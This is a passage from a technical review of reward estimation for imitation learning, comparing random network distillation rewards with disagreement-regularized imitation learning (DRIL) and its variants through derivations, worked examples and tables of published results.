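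Bayesian inference offers another measure of uncertainty. It starts with a probability distribution over functions, called the prior, and updates it on the data to get the posterior, whose spread at a point is the remaining uncertainty there. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) showed that estimates from fitting random networks never understate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate. For imitation, overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, because an underestimate would reward the learner in unfamiliar places, while an overestimate reduces its reward somewhat in familiar ones.

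Zanger and colleagues found that the ordinary RND error does not generally follow a Bayesian posterior, even at infinite width, but that a different target makes it do so. The new target is a random linear function of the predictor's initial gradients, leaving out those for the last layer. The variance of the error at $x$ is then

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

This is De Vito and colleagues' kernel estimate of the squared residual, with the neural tangent kernel and $\lambda = 0$, so here Bayesian uncertainty and distance from the estimated support are the same quantity. Whether it is zero only on the support still depends on whether the kernel separates the support.

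A linear network fails in the same way as the linear kernel in the previous section. Demonstrations that only cover values of $s$ between 0 and 1 are enough to determine $a_0$, so with $u = v = 0$ the error is also zero at $s = 100$, where the expert has never been. The error correctly measures uncertainty about the target's output there, but it doesn't measure whether the expert visits that state.

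To check the theory on finite networks, Zanger and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 10 points in three dimensions and compared RND errors with ensemble variances on 5,000 test points. The difference between the two shrank sharply as the networks got wider. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the equivalence holds for practical networks, which learn features during training instead of keeping a fixed kernel.

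### Why the support has a soft edge

In Zanger and colleagues' setting, training to convergence brings the error to zero on every demonstrated pair, however often the expert visited it. Real training stops before convergence, and the error shrinks more slowly on rare pairs. If a pair $x$ occurs $n$ times in the data and training on other pairs doesn't affect its error, its squared error after training time $t$ is its initial value times $e^{-2nkt}$, where $k = \Theta(x,x)$.

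We can apply this formula to the earlier example with one state and four actions. Suppose that in 100 steps the demonstrator takes A 90 times, B 9 times, C once and D never. The table gives the fraction of the initial squared error that remains after short, medium and long training.

| Action | Times demonstrated | $kt = 0.1$ | $kt = 0.5$ | $kt = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
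| B | 9 | 0.165 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.002 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After short training, the error for C is almost as high as for D, although the expert takes C. After long training, the error is clearly lower for the three supported actions than for D. In both cases, the error is a poor estimate of density. The same is true after medium training, when A and B have nearly the same error although the expert takes A ten times as often as B.

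In a real network, training on one pair also affects the error on similar pairs. Suppose a network is trained on a single demonstrated pair with Zanger and colleagues' modified target, and a second pair has a kernel similarity of 0.9 to the first, where every pair has similarity 1 to itself. The second pair's expected squared error falls to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ of its initial value, even if the expert never visits it. The error therefore rises gradually away from the demonstrations, and the network's architecture partly determines how far the estimated support extends.

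### Recovering a visit count

In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) try to make the error track visit counts more closely. They identify two problems with RND as an exploration bonus. Before training, all states are equally new, so they should get the same bonus, but the random networks differ more on some inputs than on others. After training, the bonus should depend on how often the agent has visited each state, but RND errors are too similar across states to reflect the visit counts.

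Distributional RND uses $N$ fixed random targets instead of one. Each time an input $x$ appears in training, the program picks one target at random and trains the predictor towards that target's output. The predictor can't match all the targets, so after $n$ appearances its best output $f_*(x)$ is the average of the $n$ outputs it was trained towards.

This average contains information about $n$. The targets are fixed, so we can compute the mean $\mu(x)$ of their outputs and the mean $B_2(x)$ of their squared outputs. The variance of a single random pick is $B_2 - \mu^2$, and an average of $n$ independent picks has a variance $n$ times smaller. It follows that

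$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_*(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2}{B_2(x) - \mu(x)^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

For example, suppose there are two targets, and their outputs for some input are $1$ and $-1$. Then $\mu = 0$ and $B_2 = 1$, so the estimate of $1/n$ is $f_*^2$. After four appearances, the average is 0 with probability 6/16, $\pm 0.5$ with probability 8/16 and $\pm 1$ with probability 2/16. The expected square is 0.25, which is the correct value of $1/n$. But in more than a third of cases the estimate is 0, which would be correct only if the predictor had seen the input infinitely often.

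Because the estimate is noisy for small $n$, Yang and colleagues combine its square root with a second term, the squared distance between the predictor's output and $\mu(x)$. This term acts as the ordinary RND error and is more reliable for rarely seen inputs. It also makes the bonuses less uneven before training. In their linear model, the expected gap between two inputs' initial bonuses is proportional to $1 + 1/N$, so going from one target to very many halves the gap, but the ratio between the two bonuses stays the same.

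Yang and colleagues measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Before training, the divergence from a uniform bonus was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for the distributional version. After training, the divergence from $1/\sqrt{n}$ was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for the distributional version, though the ranges across runs overlapped.

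The derivation treats each input separately, but a neural network shares what it learns between similar inputs. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), which draws the target's output from a normal distribution, acknowledges a similar limitation in its analysis, which assumes that the distributions for different states are independent even though similar states may have similar distributions. With continuous states and actions, exact repeats are rare, so the recovered number is better understood as a count of similar examples. Coupled distillation, a later imitation method, uses distributional RND to make its reward depend on frequencies.

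### Can RND recognise unfamiliar actions?

Researchers have disagreed about whether RND works for continuous actions. The dispute arose in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed log of behaviour and tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the log. One remedy, called anti-exploration, is to subtract an unfamiliarity score from each action's estimated value.

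In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) revisited a 2022 study by Rezaeifar and colleagues, which had concluded that RND was not discriminative enough for this purpose. They repeated the study's main test on a log of a simulated walking robot, comparing the RND error for logged actions, logged actions with added noise, and random actions. RND distinguished the logged actions from the others about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than its target, so it may have been too small to fit the target even on familiar data. They could not confirm that this explained the earlier result, because Rezaeifar and colleagues had not listed their final settings.

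Even so, an agent trained with this RND penalty performed poorly. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the policy could not find the actions with low errors. To test this, they removed the value estimates and trained the policy only to minimise the RND error while keeping some randomness. This is close to imitation, since the logged actions have the lowest errors. When the target network took the state and action as a single list of numbers, the policy's error stayed much higher than the error on logged actions. In some runs, its actions moved further from the logged ones.

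The solution was to change how the state enters the target network. In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), the main network processes the action, and the state rescales and shifts the hidden features $h$:

$$f(h,s) = \gamma(s)\odot h + \beta(s).$$

Here $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are vectors computed from the state, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Of the target designs tested, only FiLM let the policy reach low errors and reproduce the logged behaviour. With a FiLM target, a predictor that joined state and action into one list averaged 89.6 over six tasks, while one that multiplied them in its first layer averaged 99.9. These averages come from only three runs per task.

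With these changes, the agent performed about as well on simulated locomotion as EDAC, which uses up to 50 value networks. Yang and colleagues later used distributional RND in the same kind of agent and reported that it outperformed many strong recent methods.

These results mean that testing whether RED's reward separates expert actions from random ones isn't enough, because a reward can pass that test and still be hard for a policy to optimize. This difficulty may be smaller in RED than in Nikulin and colleagues' work, because their policy follows the gradient of the error directly, while many reinforcement learning algorithms only compare the rewards of actions they have tried.

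Nikulin and colleagues also found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs, a failure that Burda and colleagues did not see in their test with digits. A predictor can therefore have high errors on the expert's data if it is too small, and low errors on other data if it is too large.

### Labelling logged data with rewards

*From Novelty to Imitation* applies RND to logs that contain no rewards. Its method, ReLOAD, doesn't need the expert's actions, because the predictor learns from pairs of successive states. ReLOAD rewards every transition in the log with minus the RND error, or an exponential of that value as in RED. Implicit Q-learning, an existing offline algorithm, then learns a policy from the labelled log. The predictor trains for only 100 steps of 64 transitions each, and labelling adds less than a minute to a total run of about 20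 minutes.

The paper offers a theorem to justify the reward, but the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, and the conclusion still doesn't follow. The theorem assumes that the average error in some region off the expert's support is higher than on the support, and concludes that the average error over the whole log is higher than on the expert's data. Suppose the average error on the support is 0.1, and off the support half of the transitions have an error of 0.15 and the other half have an error of 0. The assumption holds, but the average error off the support is only 0.075, so the average over the whole log is below 0.1.

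The evidence for ReLOAD therefore comes from its experiments, which used one expert trajectory per dataset and 10 runs. The table compares ReLOAD's total scores with those of the same offline algorithm given the true rewards, and with those of AILOT, which labels data by aligning trajectories with the expert's.

| Tasks | True rewards | AILOT | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 692.4 | 732.8 | 733.2 |
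| Maze navigation (6 datasets) | 391.3 | 427.9 | 424.7 |
| Hand manipulation (8 datasets) | 118.1 | 162.2 | 165.9 |

ReLOAD scored higher than the version with true rewards in all three groups and about the same as AILOT. Two datasets in which a robot hand turns a pen account for 152.8 of the 165.9 points in the manipulation total, and the other six scores are all below 8.

ReLOAD used the trajectory with the highest true return in each log as its expert, which makes the comparison with true rewards less surprising. Someone with an unlabelled log would have to find a good trajectory another way. RND also has an easier task in ReLOAD than in RED, because it only has to score transitions already in the log. A RED learner can reach states absent from any recorded data, and it earns a high reward there if the error happens to be low.

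## How does disagreement among cloned policies become a reward?

Under idealised conditions, an RND error behaves like the spread of an ensemble's predictions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (DRIL; Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses an ensemble directly. It trains several policies by behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations, then rewards a learner for staying where those policies agree.

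The clones have plenty of data in the states the expert visits often, so their predictions there should be similar. In other states they have to extrapolate, and they may do so differently. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the learner has left the states the expert visits often, and detecting it requires no more labels from the expert.

### From clones to a reward

The method has six steps:

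1. Create several new datasets by drawing pairs from the demonstrations at random, with replacement. Each is as large as the original, but on average it contains only about 63% of the original pairs, some of them more than once.
2. Train one policy on each dataset by behavioural cloning. Brantley and colleagues used five.
3. Measure the disagreement about an action $a$ in a state $s$ as the variance of the probabilities that the $E$ clones give it:

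$$C_U(s,a) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\pi_i(a|s) - \bar\pi(a|s)\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\pi_i(a|s).$$

4. Compute this variance on the expert's data and set a threshold $q$ at a high quantile. Brantley and colleagues used the 98th percentile.
5. Define the reward as $+1$ if $C_U(s,a) \le q$ and $-1$ otherwise.
6. Train a new policy by alternating between two updates. One is a cloning step on a batch of demonstrations, and the other is a reinforcement learning step on the reward from step 5.

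For example, five clones might give an action in a familiar state the probabilities 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.89, which have a variance of 0.0002. In an unfamiliar state, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.092. If the threshold is 0.01, the first action gets a reward of $+1$ and the second gets $-1$.

The clones and the threshold don't change during step 6, so the reward is fixed, as in RED. With a threshold at the 98th percentile, about 2% of the demonstrated pairs get $-1$, so the expert's average reward is about 0.96 per step.

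The raw variance would give a reward that is never positive, so the learner could accumulate less negative reward by ending the episode early. Brantley and colleagues suggest this as a reason the version with a threshold worked better in their tests.

With continuous actions, each clone recommends a single action instead of giving a list of probabilities. The code for *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma(s)$ of these recommendations and scores the learner's action as

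$$u(s,a) = a^\top \Sigma(s)\, a.$$

If an action consists of steering and acceleration values, the diagonal of $\Sigma(s)$ contains the variances of the clones' steering and acceleration. This score depends on the size and direction of the learner's action as well as on the disagreement, so an action of zero scores zero however much the clones disagree.

For discrete actions, the same code computes a separate threshold for each action but then applies the last action's threshold to every action. The cause is a common Python mistake, in which functions created in a loop all use the loop's final value. It's unclear how much this affected the published results.

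### The action given the state, or the pair?

RED's predictor takes state-action pairs as input, so it can give a low reward to an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. As Arulkumaran and Lillrank point out, DRIL instead uses the probability of an action given the state. DRIL can therefore reward an action the expert never takes as if it were completely safe.

In the earlier example with one state and four actions, each clone learns the action frequencies in its own resampled dataset. If an action makes up a fraction $p$ of the 100 demonstrated steps, its frequency has variance $p(1-p)/100$ across resamples.

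| Action | Times demonstrated | Variance across clones | DRIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.0009 | $+1$ |
| B | 9 | 0.0008 | $+1$ |
| C | 1 | 0.0001 | $+1$ |
| D | 0 | 0 | $+1$ |

The clones agree completely about D because it appears in none of their training data. Its variance is the lowest of the four, and the expert's most frequent action has the highest. No variance exceeds the threshold of 0.0009, so all four actions earn $+1$. A well-trained RED reward would be clearly lower for D.

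DRIL relies on the cloning updates to rule out D. These updates also teach the learner to choose A, B and C about as often as the expert did, and the reward doesn't change those frequencies because it is the same for every action. DRIL can therefore match the expert's distribution in this example, which a fixed reward alone cannot ensure.

DRIL therefore combines a support-based reward with behavioral cloning. The reward mainly encourages the learner to stay in familiar states, while cloning determines what it does there. If D led off the road, reinforcement learning would discourage it too, because the clones would probably disagree in the states that followed.

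Cloning can match the frequencies of the expert's actions only if its loss allows it. The logarithmic loss does, but for continuous actions Brantley and colleagues minimised the squared error, which teaches a policy the expert's average action in each state. This is a problem if the expert alternates between several good actions. Such alternation can also make the clones disagree in familiar states.

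### The regret bound

Brantley and colleagues proved a bound on DRIL's regret, the amount by which its total cost exceeds the expert's. The proof covers $T$-step tasks with discrete actions and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step.

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $d_E(s)$ the expert's share. For any set of states $U$, define

$$\alpha(U) = \max_{\pi}\,\sup_{s\in U}\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_E(s)}, \qquad \beta(U) = \min_{s\notin U,\;a} C_U(s,a).$$

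(The subscript in $C_U$ stands for "uncertainty" and has nothing to do with the set $U$.) The first quantity is the largest factor by which any policy open to the learner could visit a state in $U$ more often than the expert does. The second is the lowest disagreement about any action in any state outside $U$. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the smallest ratio of the two over all choices of $U$:

$$\kappa = \min_U \frac{\alpha(U)}{\beta(U)}.$$

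The total cost $J$ of the policy $\hat\pi$ that DRIL finds then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + 3u\kappa\epsilon T.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the final training loss can be above the lowest possible loss, and $u$ is the most that a single action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. The result also assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

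The proof treats familiar and unfamiliar states separately. Inside $U$, the learner visits each state at most $\alpha(U)$ times as often as the expert, so its departures from the expert's behaviour there are at most $\alpha(U)$ times its cloning loss. Outside $U$, every step adds at least $\beta(U)$ to the disagreement cost, so a learner that keeps this cost low can't spend much time there.

The factor of 3 appears because the expert's policy has a combined loss of at most $2\epsilon$, and training can miss the minimum by another $\epsilon$. The expert has a nonzero loss because the clones are imperfect and disagree slightly even in states the expert visits.

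### When kappa is small

Brantley and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ for a problem with three states and two actions, which earlier researchers had used to show that cloning can fail badly. The expert starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ and stays there. A wrong first action leads to $s_2$, which the expert never visits. Each action that differs from the expert's policy has a cost of 1.

Suppose the task lasts 100 steps and a clone gets the first action wrong with probability 0.1. That step is only 1% of the expert's data, so the clone's average error on the data is 0.001. But the clone has no data for $s_2$. If it always chooses wrongly there, it incurs a cost of 1 on almost every remaining step, and its expected cost is about 10.

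For DRIL, we can take $U = \{s_0, s_1\}$. No policy can visit either state more often than the expert does, so $\alpha(U) = 1$. Brantley and colleagues assume that the clones are random draws from a Bayesian posterior. With no data for $s_2$, each clone's probability for an action there is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is about $1/12$. Therefore $\kappa$ is at most about 12, regardless of the task's length.

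One wrong action adds at most 1 to the cost in this problem, so $u = 1$ and the bound on the excess cost is $36\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this bound is 3.6, compared with 10 for the cloning bound $T^2\epsilon$. With 500 steps, it is 18, compared with 250 for cloning.

Brantley and colleagues also simulated this problem 500 times for each setting, with 1, 5 or 10 demonstrations and up to 500 steps. Cloning did well on average but sometimes had very high regret, especially with few demonstrations. DRIL's regret stayed low in all trials and hardly grew with task length, even with one demonstration.

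### When the bound says little

DRIL's bound is lower than the cloning bound only if $3u\kappa$ is less than $T$. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most $1/4$, so $\kappa$ is at least 4 unless $U$ contains every state, and it can be far larger.

Rarely visited expert states are one cause. Suppose the expert spends one step in 10,000 in some state, and another policy could stay there almost all the time. If $U$ includes this state, $\alpha(U)$ is close to 10,000. If $U$ leaves it out, the clones are required to disagree about every action there, but they may have seen enough examples to agree.

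Another problem is that $\beta(U)$ is a minimum over all excluded states and all actions. If a game has a useless button, all the clones may give it a probability near zero even in unfamiliar states, which makes $\beta(U)$ close to zero and $\kappa$ very large. The same happens if the clones all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Running DRIL doesn't require knowing $\kappa$, but computing the bound for a real task does. Brantley and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ only for the three-state problem and left a wider study to future work. Their proof also uses the raw variance, whereas their main experiments use the reward of $+1$ or $-1$.

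The comparison with cloning has weakened as well, because of Foster and colleagues' later result that cloning a deterministic expert can avoid quadratic growth.

### The original experiments

Brantley and colleagues tested DRIL on six image-based Atari games. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning, and each learner received between 1 and 20 recorded trajectories. DRIL beat cloning in most games and with most numbers of demonstrations, often by a wide margin. It also matched the expert in many cases, although, according to a note in the code, a normalisation bug made the experts play worse than their published scores.

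"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" reports failed attempts to get GAIL working on these Atari games. GAIL was tuned on Breakout with 10 demonstrations, and no setting tried beat behavior cloning. The paper acknowledges that more sophisticated adversarial training might do better.

"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" compared several versions of DRIL on three games, with three expert trajectories each, to find out which parts of the method mattered. The table gives the game scores.

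| Method | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL, five clones | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2033.4 |
| DRIL, dropout | 581.4 | 205.4 | 2124.5 |
| DRIL with the raw variance | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1265.5 |
| DRIL without cloning updates | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

The dropout version trains one clone instead of five. It switches off a random 10% of the units in most layers, repeats this five times and measures how much the predictions vary. It did about as well as the full ensemble.

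Removing the cloning updates reduced the score by at least 70% in all three games. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the disagreement reward alone did worse than cloning alone. This fits the four-action example, where the reward did not favor the expert's actions. These results also matter for interpreting later comparisons, because Arulkumaran and Lillrank left out the cloning updates when they tested DRIL against other methods.

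In Breakout, the disagreement reward alone did much better than cloning alone. A player who survives longer usually scores more, so a learner can benefit just from getting $+1$ at most steps. In the published training curves, the average reward rises from roughly 0.7 towards 1 in Breakout and stays around 0.9 or higher in three other games. An average of 0.7 means that 15% of steps get $-1$.

Brantley and colleagues also ran six continuous control tasks, including simulated walking robots and a lunar lander. Cloning was much stronger here and matched the expert in several tasks with as few as three trajectories. DRIL did about as well as cloning in most tasks, except on a two-legged walker, where DRIL did better with one, three or five trajectories.

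GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two of the robots, but worse than both DRIL and cloning on the lander and a harder walking task. DRIL's main advantage in these experiments was therefore in image-based games where cloning failed.

### A continuous reward with a mean of zero

Like the 0-or-1 support reward, a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ gives no credit for partial progress. Ford, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)*, replaced it with

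$$r_i = -\alpha(u_i - \bar u_i), \qquad \bar u_i = \gamma \bar u_{i-1} + (1-\gamma)u_{i-1}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the standard deviation of the clones' predictions at step $i$, and $\bar u_i$ is a running average of the learner's recent values. They used $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. (These symbols are unrelated to the $\alpha$ and $u$ in the regret bound and to the discount factor.)

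Suppose the running average of disagreement is 0.2. A step with a disagreement of 0.1 gets a reward of $+1$, and a step with 0.3 gets $-1$. Once the learner lowers its average to 0.1, a step with 0.1 gets zero reward, and the learner has to reach more familiar states, where disagreement is below 0.1, to get a positive reward.

Subtracting the average is meant to remove the incentive to shorten or prolong an episode. Ford and colleagues first tried a reward that only penalised disagreement. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their agents quickly left the permitted area to end the episode and avoid further penalties. A reward that is usually positive instead encourages the learner to prolong the episode.

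CMZ-DRIL doesn't use a fixed reward, so the same state-action pair can earn different amounts at different times. But the method still doesn't match frequencies, because its running average tracks overall disagreement rather than how often the learner takes each action.

Ford and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated robots, with one demonstration of about 1,000 steps for each, and on a navigation task called PyUXV, with five short demonstrations. They ran five trials on each robot, varying the data and starting weights between trials. The table gives the average true reward, with standard deviations in brackets.

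| Task | Cloning | DRIL reward | CMZ-DRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 708 (162) | 277 (60.9) | 1690 (360) |
| Hopper | 704 (248) | 244 (23.0) | 1140 (514) |
| PyUXV | −52.6 (45.0) | not tested | −34.8 (29.4) |

The new reward more than doubled the cloning score on Half Cheetah. Ford and colleagues also trained learners on the true reward as an approximate upper limit. CMZ-DRIL closed about half the gap between training with no extra reward and that limit.

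CMZ-DRIL's paths were closer to the expert's than the clones' were, but its individual actions were clearly closer only on Half Cheetah. Ford and colleagues suggest that returning to familiar states may sometimes require an action the expert wouldn't have taken.

The DRIL column is weaker evidence. In Ford and colleagues' own implementation, DRIL with its original threshold settings scored far below cloning, whereas Brantley and colleagues had found the two about equal on similar robots. Ford and colleagues also left DRIL out of the navigation task because they had no threshold for it. But the original method calculates the threshold from the demonstrations, and Brantley and colleagues used the 98th percentile in all their tasks.

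### A racing car with images and continuous actions

The original experiments used either images with discrete actions or simple inputs with continuous actions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) combined images with continuous actions in CarRacing, a top-down driving simulation.

Each episode takes place on a new track. The learner sees the last four frames in greyscale and chooses two numbers between $-1$ and 1, one for steering and one that runs from full brake to full throttle. The track's tiles are worth 1,000 points in total, and the score drops by 0.1 per frame. An episode ends when the car has covered every tile, strayed too far from the track, or driven for 1,000 frames. By convention, an average score above 900 counts as solving the task.

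Petrazzini and Antonelo varied the learner's action distribution. A Gaussian policy draws actions from a bell curve, so some fall outside the permitted range and have to be clipped to it. A Beta policy draws actions only from within that range. The demonstrations came from a Gaussian expert, whose actions were clipped, and a Beta expert. Learners received either one or 20 trajectories, all with scores above 900.

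In every setting, the disagreement reward came from five Gaussian clones. The learner also started as a clone, then trained for about three million steps, alternating between cloning and reinforcement learning. Petrazzini and Antonelo tested the initial clone, the best policy found during training and the final policy on 100 tracks each. The table gives the average scores with actions sampled from each policy's distribution.

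| Expert actions | Trajectories | Learner | Initial clone | Best DRIL policy | Final DRIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 1 | Gaussian | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| Clipped | 1 | Beta | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| Clipped | 20 | Gaussian | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Clipped | 20 | Beta | 758 | 572 | 241 |
| Bounded | 1 | Gaussian | 75 | 341 | 184 |
| Bounded | 1 | Beta | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| Bounded | 20 | Gaussian | 137 | 720 | 240 |
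| Bounded | 20 | Beta | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With one trajectory, the best DRIL policy scored 61% higher than the best clone on clipped demonstrations (348 against 216) and 112% higher on bounded ones (341 against 161). With 20 trajectories, there was less room for improvement, and DRIL scored 6% higher on clipped demonstrations and 7% lower on bounded ones. Both of these differences are small enough to be due to chance variation between tracks.

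Part of the gain for Gaussian learners may come from correcting a weakness of the clones. Cloning with a squared error trains a Gaussian policy's average action but not how widely its actions vary. With 20 bounded trajectories, the Gaussian clone scored 137 when it sampled its actions and 617 when it always used the average one. The best DRIL policy scored 720 with sampling and 656 with the average action, so its advantage over the clone was much smaller when both used their average actions. With one bounded trajectory, a clone using its average action scored 194, and measuring against that score would reduce the 112% gain to 76%.

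The larger problem is that Petrazzini and Antonelo used the true score to choose the best policies, saving a new one whenever the average over the last 10 episodes reached a new high. Someone using DRIL because no score is available couldn't do this. Petrazzini and Antonelo chose the initial clones without the score, using prediction error on held-out demonstrations.

Without the true score, the obvious choice is the final policy, which loses most of the gains. In the setting with the highest score, DRIL's score fell from 802 to 218 by the end of training, about half that of the clone it started from. In three of the four sets of demonstrations, both final policies scored below the best clone. The exception was one bounded trajectory, where the final Gaussian policy scored 184 and the best clone scored 161.

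Each setting also had only one training run. Testing on 100 tracks shows how much a policy's score varies between tracks, but not how much the policy might differ between training runs.

A faulty implementation seems unlikely to explain the decline. Petrazzini and Antonelo first tested their code on two tasks like those in the original paper. On Breakout with one trajectory, DRIL scored 355 and cloning scored 5. On the lunar lander, DRIL raised the score from 194 to 257 with one trajectory and made little difference with 20 trajectories.

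### Why the reward stayed near +1

The Beta learners got a reward of $+1$ on most of their first 1,000 training steps, even when the car was scoring badly or leaving the track, because the disagreement score rarely crossed the threshold. This reward gave little information about which actions to prefer, but the reinforcement learning updates still moved the policy away from the initial clone.

The formula for continuous actions helps explain this. Suppose the car approaches a bend and the clones disagree about steering, with a variance of 0.09, but agree about the throttle. The covariance matrix then has 0.09 in the steering position and zeros elsewhere, so the score is $0.09$ times the square of the learner's steering value. If the threshold is 0.02, the rewards are:

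| Learner's steering | Disagreement score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full lock) | 0.09 | $-1$ |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | $+1$ |
| 0 (straight ahead) | 0 | $+1$ |

A car that drives straight off the bend at full throttle therefore gets $+1$, although the clones disagree about the decision that matters. A car that steers gently in the wrong direction also gets $+1$. Petrazzini and Antonelo note that a Beta learner can drive badly within the permitted range without producing much disagreement along the direction of its actions. The clones may also agree in some off-track states, where no way of scoring disagreement would help.

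A reward that is nearly always $+1$ also favours long episodes over fast laps. Completing the track ends the episode, so a car that finishes early collects less reward than one that keeps driving until the 1,000-frame limit.

This doesn't fully explain the decline. The Gaussian learners' scores crossed the threshold more often, but these learners also got much worse after their peak. DRIL still worked in Brantley and colleagues' Atari games, where the reward was close to $+1$ most of the time. Petrazzini and Antonelo tried changing the reward, adding more clones and using wider networks, but none of these stopped the decline. They list several other possible causes, including the balance between cloning and reinforcement learning updates, without settling on one.

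## When is staying on the expert's support enough?

RED and DRIL estimate the expert's support imperfectly, so when they fail, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the estimate or the aim of staying on the support. To judge the aim, suppose the estimate is perfect and the learner earns the 0-or-1 support reward. Staying on the support is enough if the expert is deterministic, because the support then contains only one action for each state the expert visits. It is also enough if the expert varies its actions but all of them are equally good.

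### One action per state

Wang and colleagues claim, without proof, that a learner with the full support reward imitates a deterministic expert exactly. The claim follows by a short induction if we assume the learner never leaves the support.

1. At step 0, the learner and the expert have the same distribution over states, because the environment chooses the starting state.
2. Suppose they have the same distribution over states at step $t$. Any state the learner might be in is then one the expert visits, so it has exactly one supported action. Both of them take that action, and so they have the same distribution over state-action pairs at step $t$.
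3. The next state depends only on the current pair, so they also have the same distribution over states at step $t+1$.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers the whole run. The two distributions agree at every step, and so do the occupancy measures.

The learner therefore matches the expert's frequencies, even though the reward contains no information about them. When the expert is deterministic, the environment alone determines how often each state-action pair occurs. The environment can be arbitrarily random, as long as it is the same for the learner and the expert.

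The expert has to be deterministic given the state the learner sees. If a driver brakes for traffic lights but the recorded state leaves out the lights, the demonstrations will show the driver both braking and continuing in what looks like the same state.

### Occasional departures

A trained learner usually makes some mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the share of its normalised occupancy measure that lies off the expert's support, so that its average support reward is $1-\delta$. We can bound its distance from the expert with a coupling, which runs the two side by side. They start in the same state, and as long as they have taken the same actions, the environment moves both to the same next state. The coupling doesn't change how either behaves on its own.

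Let $T$ be the step at which the learner first takes an unsupported action. The two runs are identical before $T$, so they can only differ from then on. Those steps make up

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \cdots\right) = \gamma^T$$

of the discounted time. (If the learner never leaves the support, this share is zero.) The probabilities that the two occupancy measures give to any event can't differ by more than the average share of time in which the runs differ, so $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) \le \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$.

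Step $T$ is itself off the support, and it makes up $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ of the time. The learner may also leave the support again later, so $\delta \ge (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the distance is at most 0.1. It is also at least 0.001, because the learner spends that share of its time off the support and the expert spends none.

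Where the distance falls in this range depends on what happens after a mistake. If the learner stays off the support for the rest of the run, every step from $T$ onwards counts towards $\delta$, and the distance is exactly $\delta$. The worst case occurs when a brief mistake has lasting consequences.

For example, suppose a car starts at a junction. The expert's action there leads to a motorway 99% of the time and to a side road the other 1%, when the motorway is closed. The car then stays on whichever road it reached. Another action, which the expert never takes, always leads to the side road. A learner that takes this action in 10% of runs is off the support for only one step in each of those runs, so $\delta = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. After that step it drives along the side road as the expert would and earns the full support reward. But it reaches the side road in 10.9% of runs instead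 of 1%, and its distance from the expert is 0.099, almost the maximum that the bound allows.

For a true reward between 0 and 1, the average reward per step can fall short of the expert's by at most the total variation distance. The discounted total can therefore fall short by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is 10 out of a possible 100 in this case. If the motorway is worth 1 per step and the side road nothing, the learner in the example loses about 9.8. Its total support reward is 99.9 out of 100, so a tiny loss of support reward can hide a true loss about a hundred times as large.

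The bound for behavioural cloning also contains the squared horizon, but its error is measured in the expert's states, where cloning minimises it. $\delta$ is measured in the learner's own states, including those it reaches by mistake. A learner that leaves the expert's states and does not return has a large $\delta$, which reinforcement learning can reduce.

### Recovering from mistakes

The junction example goes so badly because the car can never return to the motorway. In *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Ciosek (2021) derived a bound that accounts for both recovery and finite data.

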